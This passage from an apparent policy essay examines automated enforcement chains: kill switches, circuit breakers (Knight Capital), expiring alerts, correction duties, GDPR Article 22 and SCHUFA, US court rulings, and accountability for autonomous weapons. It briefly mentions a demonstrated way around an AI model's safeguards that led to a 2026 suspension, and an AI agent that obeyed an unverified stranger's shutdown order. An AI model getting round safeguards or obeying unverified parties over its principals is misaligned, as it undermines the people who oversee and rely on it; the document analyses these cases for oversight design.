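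Article 79 of the Act lets national authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. Perez is therefore a little too harsh in objecting that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. But the company has up to 15 working days to comply, which is far too slow for a false gun alert.

A larger problem for enforcement chains is that the stop function in Article 14 applies to one system, so it can pause only one link. If somebody had pressed a stop button on Omnilert at 7:18, the cameras would have stopped scanning for guns, but the police would still have been on their way to Allen. Makers of enforcement software could add a second function that sends a cancellation to everyone who received an alert, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require it.

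### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that pauses automated activity when a measured limit is crossed, so no person has to notice the problem first. American stock exchanges, for example, normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. In the crash of May 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading was enough to steady prices. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, points out that such a rule requires no model of how the market works. This makes the rule simple to write, but also means it offers only weak assurance of safety.

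A market-wide breaker can miss a failure at a single firm, as it did at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. According to an October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers before trading on 1 August 2012 but missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades and lost more than $460 million. The market as a whole barely moved, so the index-based breaker did not trip.

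Knight's system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not treat such messages as alarms. While looking for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

Knight had also set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but its programs kept sending orders after the account passed it. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions had grown at a steady pace, the account would have passed the limit in about one second.

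A broker kill switch, which is designed for this situation, blocks all of one firm's new orders and usually cancels those still waiting, while everyone else keeps trading. Someone can trigger it manually, or it can trigger automatically when the firm reaches a set limit. It took Knight's staff most of the 45 minutes to detect the problem and decide what to do, so a manual switch would have helped only if they had been willing to press it before they understood the fault.

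Banks could apply the same idea to account freezes. A bank that normally freezes 100 accounts a day might set a breaker to pause its software at 150. If a bad update started freezing accounts at a rate of 100,000 a day, the breaker would trip after about two minutes. But a real wave of fraud could trip it too, and thieves might set off false alarms to switch off the bank's defences. The software should therefore fall back to a milder measure, such as holding only the suspicious payments until staff have looked at the surge.

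A breaker that trips on unusual volume can't detect a fault that was already present when its limit was set. Wells Fargo's filter froze more than a million accounts over more than five years, or about 500 a day. If the filter had been faulty from the start, a breaker calibrated to its usual output would never have tripped. A better measure would be the share of frozen customers whom the bank later cleared. If that share rose from 10% to 40%, something would be wrong even if the number of freezes stayed the same.

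### Limits set in advance

An institution can restrict in advance what its software may do. Manheim points out that requiring a person to approve every decision removes the speed that made automation attractive, and that a person watching a very fast system can't follow it. He proposes that people set and adjust the limits at human speed, while the software acts freely within them.

His example is a system that automatically bans propaganda accounts. An attacker could feed it messages designed to train it to ban innocent people. To guard against this, the system could monitor the accounts it examines for sudden changes in behaviour, and either stop itself or keep the new data out of its training until someone has reviewed them. It could also need a person's approval to suspend certain kinds of account. Manheim knew of no system that worked this way in 2018, so his paper proposes a design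 but doesn't show that it works.

Limits like these suit enforcement because they can match the severity of an action to the quality of the evidence. A camera alert might send staff to look but never call the police by itself. A payment nine layers down a trail might justify holding the traced sum but nothing more. The limits work even when a reviewer is tired or absent. But managers can loosen them after a scandal about a missed criminal, so an agency should record who changed a limit and why.

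### Expiry dates and corrections

A restriction with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. Thailand's seven-day limit on holds without new evidence worked this way, but its promise to release innocent people within one working day depended on a review. Some emergency powers in other fields also expire automatically. For example, the American environmental regulator can issue certain emergency orders on its own authority, but they last no more than 60 days.

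The main benefit is that the restriction then ends if no further message arrives. Victorian railways also had rules for missing messages. Crews placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn approaching trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, as Perez explains, a driver who heard one go off and received no further signal had to assume danger. Stopping a train is usually safe when communication fails. With many hotlists, however, police keep stopping the motorist if no update arrives, which is safe only if the entry is still correct.

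Expiry dates create work for staff. If a police force had 10,000 entries that expired every 30 days, and each took five minutes to check, it would need about 830 hours a month for renewals. Staff may then renew everything with one click, without checking it. The agency could require a new fact for each renewal, such as a call to the car's owner, or use longer periods for serious crimes. Expiry also can't prevent harm that happens before an entry expires. Even if the gun alert had expired after an hour, police would have handcuffed Allen long before then.

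Once an error is known, a correction should go to everyone who received the original alert, directly or indirectly. But if the correction has to be passed on five times, with a 90% chance of success at each step, it reaches the last recipient only 59% of the time. If each recipient has to confirm receipt, and the sender tries once more when no confirmation arrives, the chance of success rises to 99% at each step and 95% for the whole chain. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which it won't be if the sender has the wrong address.

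Checking the original record just before acting avoids most of those steps. An officer's computer could query the issuing organisation's records to check whether the alert is still valid, replacing five forwarded messages with one query. This catches only errors the issuer knows about. The system also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. Police shouldn't ignore a report of a gun because a server is down, but they could treat it as unconfirmed and approach more cautiously.

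Cancellations also need protection, because a thief has a reason to cancel the alert on a stolen car. The agent that obeyed a stranger's shutdown order did so because nobody had verified the sender.

Two American examples in Perez show that the law can require a recall to extend to copies. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, platforms must remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission went further in 2021 with Everalbum, which had trained face recognition software on users' photographs without proper consent. It ordered the company to delete certain face data and the models and algorithms developed from those photographs. Regulators could treat a false fraud report the same way, since deleting the report does little for a customer if a bank keeps the risk score based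 on it. But the Commission relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied, and an outsider can't easily tell whether anyone has kept a copy of a model.

Some effects remain even when a recall works perfectly. A bank can refund a fee and write to a landlord, but nobody can undo the experience of being held at gunpoint. Baltimore County offered counselling, and Allen's grandfather said a month later that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had surrounded him.

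### The danger of stopping too much

Halting a system that is working properly also does harm, so the formula used for Robodebt, which weighs the harm of acting wrongly against the good of acting rightly, applies to a pause too. If an hour without a fraud filter would cost $20,000 in thefts, and an hour with a faulty one would cost customers $180,000, a 10% chance of a fault is enough to justify a pause. If the pause lasts long enough for thieves to notice and thefts rise to $180,000 an hour, the chance of a fault must be at least 50%. A short pause on weak evidence is therefore often sensible, but extending it should require better evidence.

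An American government order in June 2026 shows how a stop can reach further than its stated target. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, had only 90 minutes to act, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

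The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It is hard to judge from public information whether the danger justified the order. The wider withdrawal had an obvious drawback, though, because it also took a defensive tool away from the American organisations that the government had wanted to have it. Anthropic's managers knew whom the withdrawal would affect, so it was not unintended escalation in the sense used for enforcement chains, although the order left them little choice.

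The stop was broad because there was no finer control. Banks cause the same problem when they can only freeze an entire account. A company that may have to restrict some users at short notice should be able to separate them from the rest before the order arrives, though checking everyone's nationality would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

A stop can also do damage that continues after it is lifted. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the department then issued a second ban with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the blowout may have contributed to both.

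### Lac-Mégantic and the state a stop leaves behind

On the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, in line with railway instructions. The brakes slowly lost air pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

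The train had been stationary for hours, and switching off a burning locomotive was reasonable, but the engine was also helping to keep the train in place. Perez notes that Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped.

Enforcement systems can have similar hidden dependencies. A bank that shuts down its whole fraud platform may also shut down the screen that staff use to release accounts, which would leave every existing freeze in place. A police force that disconnects from a faulty national database may stop receiving cancellations while old alerts remain in its patrol cars. Before an emergency, somebody should work out what will happen to each restriction if the system that imposed it goes offline. For a weakly supported freeze, the safest option is probably to hold the disputed sum and release everything else. For a well-supported arrest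 warrant, it may be to leave the warrant in force and have officers confirm it by telephone.

Restarting a halted system needs as much planning as stopping it. American aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before they had established a cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The order set no date for the plane's return. The authorities lifted it in November 2020, but each aircraft had to undergo specified corrections before flying again. Anthropic's models also returned in stages, after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

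A bank could restart a repaired fraud filter on a tenth of its accounts and have staff investigate every freeze. If they find no wrongful freezes among 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. At ten freezes a day, reaching 300 would take a month. The bank should not make customers whose accounts the old filter froze wait for the result.

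## Who is responsible when no one decided

In the Plymouth stop, a clerk typed in a lost plate, Flock's software forwarded a match and officers acted on it, but nobody chose to surround an innocent man's car. In most enforcement chains, the people who supply the data can say they only supplied it, those who pass on the alert can say they only passed it on, and those who act can say they only followed the alert. They may all be right, which leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

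When many officials contribute to a result, it is hard to find one who deserves the blame for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises because a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Most chains of automated enforcement have Thompson's problem rather than Matthias's, since they rely on tools that don't learn, such as lists of stolen licence plates. That is mildly encouraging, because ordinary rules about organisations can deal with Thompson's problem.

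Being responsible can mean deserving blame, owing compensation or having to fix the problem, and the same person doesn't have to do all three. Hertz paid its $168 million without admitting fault. A law could likewise make a bank compensate a customer within a week for wrongly freezing their account, even if no one has proved that a bank employee behaved badly.

### The moral crumple zone

People looking for someone to blame often pick whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", which protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

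Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. Operators there made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also followed instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish argues that the operators received blame out of proportion to the control they had, not that they did nothing wrong.

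She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. When she wrote, it was still unclear whether the safety driver would face charges. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, who was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management and found that its software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and punishing the driver would not correct those problems.

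Enforcement chains sometimes produce a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. Investigators blamed Patriot operators for shooting down the Navy jet in 2003, although the published summary left the system's misidentification unexplained. But in the face recognition cases, little blame fell on anyone. Fargo maintains that nobody broke the law in arresting Angela Lipps, and the officer who swore the affidavit against Robert Dillon became a corporal. Whether the nearest human takes the blame seems to depend on how well the law and the employer protect that person, and police officers have much more protection than a test driver. Green warns that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and software vendors shift accountability to junior staff. This is most likely to happen where the staff lack such protection.

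### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law offers a way to keep the first party in the chain from shifting responsibility to the second. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

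When several organisations contribute to an outcome, much depends on which of them made the "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

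On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

The judges worried that if the bank's refusal were the only decision, the agency that calculated the score would not owe the applicant the explanation that comes with Article 22, and the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the company actually used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs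 the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a lender also can't protect the credit agency by having a clerk approve every refusal, because a computer still produced the score and the clerk relied heavily on it.

### Three links instead of two

Suppose a fraud-checking company's software rates a woman as high risk. Her bank's software closes her account and reports the closure to a database, and a landlord's software finds the report and rejects her application for a flat.

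If the bank closes 95 of every 100 accounts with that rating, the rating is probably a decision under the SCHUFA reasoning, in addition to the closure itself. If landlords reject 90 of every 100 applicants with such a report, she has a good argument that the automatic report is a decision, as well as the rejection. She could then demand an explanation from any of the three companies.

She couldn't easily hold the fraud-checking company responsible for the loss of the flat. About 86 in 100 people with its rating would be rejected (95% of 90%), but the company never dealt with a landlord. The court examined one connection between a score and its user, and its reasoning extends naturally to the next pair of links but less clearly to the whole chain. She might still claim compensation from the company under another part of the GDPR if she could prove that it broke the rules and that this caused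 her loss. The company's connection to that loss would be weaker still if the landlord saw only a bounced rent payment, because a missed payment is a fact about her rather than a score.

The reasoning has other limits. The court didn't define "strongly", so it is unclear whether Article 22 applies if a bank acts on 40 ratings in 100. Article 22 also doesn't apply to a record that a person typed, such as the entry for "34 DTM" or many of Hertz's theft reports. The GDPR generally doesn't cover police work on crime, which falls under a separate directive with a similar but weaker rule. That rule lets governments authorise solely automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

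Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask a person to review an assessment of their creditworthiness if it involved automated processing, even if a human also took part. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. This proposal was separate from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

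Britain has loosened its version further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided the organisation tells the person, lets her respond and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop companies from avoiding the rules by having a clerk approve everything. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, so it is less certain there whether the rules cover a company that only supplies scores.

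### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Victims have to bring their claims under older laws, and two Supreme Court decisions show how much those laws can leave uncovered.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer's credit report from TransUnion, a large credit agency, carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on the Treasury's sanctions list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The salesman refused to sell to him, so Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not the birth dates that could have distinguished Ramirez from the people on the list.

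Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million in total. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the court examined. The majority accepted that these people had suffered a real injury, similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had no proof that anyone outside the company had seen the false alerts in their files. The court compared these alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer.

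The comparison is fair for a letter that nobody plans to send, but a credit file exists so that the agency can sell reports from it. TransUnion sent out reports on about 23% of the group in seven months. If that rate had continued and everyone had been equally likely to apply for credit, it would have sent out reports on about 83% within four years. The dissenting judges made a similar point about risk.

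The decision leaves people without a federal claim for damages before the error triggers the next step, when a correction would help them most. They can still ask the agency to correct the file. A federal court may order a company to change its conduct if the future harm is imminent and substantial, and some state courts have looser rules about who can sue. But many people don't know the alert is there, and a company that expects to pay only for the errors it sends out has less reason to look for the rest.

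### Herring v. United States

In July 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator who knew him asked a clerk to check for warrants. She found none, so he had her call neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active warrant for failing to appear in court. Officers followed Herring, stopped him and searched him and his vehicle. They found methamphetamine and a pistol, which he couldn't legally own because of a felony conviction.

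Dale County had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. When the Dale County clerk looked for the paper copy, she discovered the mistake and called back. Only 10 to 15 minutes had passed since the first call, but the officers had already made the arrest.

In 2009 the Supreme Court refused Herring's request to exclude the drugs and the gun as evidence, again by five votes to four. The majority assumed that the arrest had violated his constitutional rights. It held that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that a record keeper's isolated negligence, only indirectly connected to the arrest, was not serious enough to justify letting a guilty man go free. Courts could still exclude evidence obtained through deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances through "recurring or systemic negligence".

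The ruling is defensible as applied to Herring, who did have the drugs and the gun. The larger problem is that an innocent driver has few remedies. Excluding evidence doesn't help her because there is none to exclude. If she sues the officer, he will usually have immunity for reasonably relying on the database. If she sues the county, a federal civil rights claim generally requires a policy or custom behind the violation, and one clerk's oversight is neither. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg raised some of these difficulties in her dissent and argued that even negligent record keeping can be deterred.

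The exception for systemic negligence could matter more now that some police forces count false alerts, and it leaves forces that keep no count in a better legal position than those that do. A defendant in Los Angeles could cite the Inspector General's count of cars that turned out not to be stolen. In Herring's case, by contrast, the investigator and the Coffee County clerk could remember no earlier mistake of this kind.

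### What "meaningful human control" means for weapons

In debates about weapons, people usually discuss responsibility in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 promoted from 2013. Almost everyone agrees that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have that control, but there is no agreement on what would be enough.

In their philosophical account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible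 for its effects.

Patriot failed the first condition when it destroyed the Tornado, because its broad criteria for a missile didn't match what the crew wanted to shoot down. The second condition is harder to judge, because the crew didn't understand how the computer could misclassify an aircraft, while Army testers knew about such errors but weren't in Kuwait. On a strict reading, nobody met this condition, since the people with the knowledge weren't the ones with the authority to fire. The same test applies to the Plymouth stop, where Flock's engineers understood partial matching but the officers didn't.

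The two conditions don't require anyone to approve each shot. This helps when there are only seconds to respond, and it draws attention to designers and commanders as well as the crew. Critics may reasonably object that a weapon could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it. The phrase "relevant moral reasons" is also vague, since a general and a civilian in the target area would list different ones. And tracing could create a crumple zone if an army appointed an officer to accept responsibility without giving her the power to change the system.

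Existing law covers only some of these cases. Commanders can be criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates, but that rule doesn't cover a missile battery, which can't commit a crime. A commander who deploys a weapon he knows to be indiscriminate is clearly responsible, but his responsibility is much less clear if he reasonably trusted a test report that was wrong.

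### American policy in 2026

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than "meaningful human control". The weapons must also work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow someone to end their use, according to a letter from US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

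Gallego worried that the Pentagon would weaken these rules. On 5 June 2026, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update them within 90 days and review them every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had met it.

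A summary accompanying Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. That is broadly right, but the accountability clause is narrower than this suggests. It makes commanders answerable for duties concerning free speech, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't identify who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

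The Pentagon's internal planning points towards less direct human control. In April the department approved a new targeting doctrine, which it didn't publish but Bloomberg News obtained. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future.

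Congress may add a firmer rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final text, so the provision may not survive.

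### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. One of the guiding principles its members agreed on in 2019 is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify which human is responsible.

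Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding agreement at the convention's Review Conference in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block it.

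The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* saw it as another two-year delay after more than a decade of talks.

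The campaigners' pessimism seems more justified. The same countries can still block the result in 2028, although the new mandate is stronger than an agreement to keep talking because it requires the experts to produce a text by a set date. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, so there may be enough support for a treaty outside the convention. Governments left consensus talks in this way to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither ban, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

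The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others. Banning unpredictable weapons would also help to assign responsibility, because a commander who may use only weapons whose effects she can foresee would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have known what would happen.

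### A named owner for the whole chain

One proposal for civilian and military chains is to appoint a person to answer for the result, from the first record to the last action. The Australian defence department has a limited version. As Blycha and colleagues describe it, each function that uses AI must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, and officers must document every transfer of accountability.

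Naming an owner works best inside one organisation. In Plymouth, the chain ran through a sheriff's department, the FBI, a private company and a city police force, none of which could give orders to the others. A legislature could make the operator of the shared list the owner, because only the operator can see both the entries and the agencies that use them. The FBI would object, with some justice, that it hadn't entered the plate or stopped the car. The owner would also need staff and the power to halt the chain. American law doesn't give anyone that power, as Perez observes about AI systems generally. Without it, the owner would be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

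### Joint liability

Under joint liability, a victim can claim the full loss from any responsible party, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. The GDPR already works this way for organisations involved in the same processing that share responsibility for the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove how much of the harm each organisation caused, which she usually can't do from outside.

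Joint liability with equal shares pays the victim in full but can fail to encourage checks that cost less than the harm they prevent. Suppose one report in 1,000 is false and each false report causes $90,000 of harm, an average of $90 per report. A $40 check by the sender would halve the errors and so prevent $45 of harm per report. A sender that bears the whole cost of the harm will make the check. If three parties in the chain split that cost equally, the sender saves only $15 and won't. The shares should instead depend on who could have prevented the error most cheaply, though working that out in court is expensive.

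The main objection to liability is that people would report fewer crimes. American law protects banks from liability for reporting suspicious transactions for this reason. A fair compromise would keep that protection for the report but withdraw it from any link in the chain that ignores later evidence. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would go further. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could deter companies from using AI agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk. Some deterrence may be welcome for agents whose actions can lead to arrests.

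### A duty to pass on corrections

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. American credit law is weaker, because an agency that deletes a false item must notify recent recipients only if the consumer asks and names them, which is difficult if she doesn't know who bought her report.

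A broader duty would require every organization in the chain to record where it sent an alert and to forward any correction. This is probably the cheapest of the proposals, because computers already send the original alerts. The record of recipients would contain sensitive information, and in a secret investigation the police may need to delay telling some recipients about a correction. A more basic weakness is that the duty to forward corrections begins only when someone accepts that the entry is wrong, which would have been too late for Feder.

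### Incident reporting

Airline pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and in return they usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. The reports reveal hazards that no single airline would notice. Enforcement agencies could report wrongful freezes and stops in the same way. The EU's AI Act is stricter and requires the makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

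Reports of wrongful stops are most useful alongside the total number of stops, because 50 errors could come from 100 stops or from 50,000. The main drawbacks of reporting are the staff time it takes and the legal risk. After *Herring*, an agency's error reports could become evidence of its own systemic negligence. Keeping the reports confidential would make agencies less afraid to report errors, but it would also hide the evidence from victims. One solution is to keep staff names confidential while publishing error rates and telling each victim what happened.

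### Authorisation before the act

The most ambitious proposal would make every automated action depend on a named person's authority. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues describe, starts with a register linking each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Lawyers and managers write the system's permissions as rules a computer can apply. Before each action, a separate program checks the rules and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a human. It then records the verdict, the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the data.

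A commander could require several officers' programs to agree before a weapon fires. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains loses contact with its base. An onboard chip still blocks any manoeuvre outside the mission plan, and the drone's authority lapses at the plan's limits. The officer who approved the plan remains on record as the person who set its scope.

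This would make it much easier to reconstruct an event, and because a computer applies the rules, it needn't slow routine actions. But it would check only whether an action was authorized, not whether the information behind it was correct. The Plymouth officers were entitled to stop a car whose plate was listed as stolen, so a rule that allowed such stops would have allowed this one. Four police cars would still have surrounded Feder, though he would have known immediately afterwards who made the entry instead of spending weeks finding out.

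The proposal could also hold a named person responsible for decisions that nobody really made. An officer who approves a rule in March may be on record as responsible for 10,000 actions by June, none of which she saw. That is fair if she could foresee what the rule would do and change it when it went wrong. Otherwise she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control, and the only difference is that her role is assigned earlier, when she approves the rule. The design is largely untested. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

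Armed forces may resist any step that adds delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September Hegseth signed a memo on approving anti-drone equipment that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Under the memo, legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days, and each approval hurdle must have a responsible owner and a deadline. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance, apparently the same memo. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the equipment, but it shows that the Pentagon can make a named person responsible for each step when it wants to, in this case to hold someone accountable for delays.

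For civilian chains, joint liability and the duty to pass on corrections would work better together. An organization in the chain that knew of an error and failed to forward the correction could owe the full cost of whatever happened next. This would cover the case of a Hertz customer arrested in a car the company had already recovered. The rule should also extend to errors that a reasonable check would have found. Those checks could start with databases that accept five characters of a seven-character plate without a warning.
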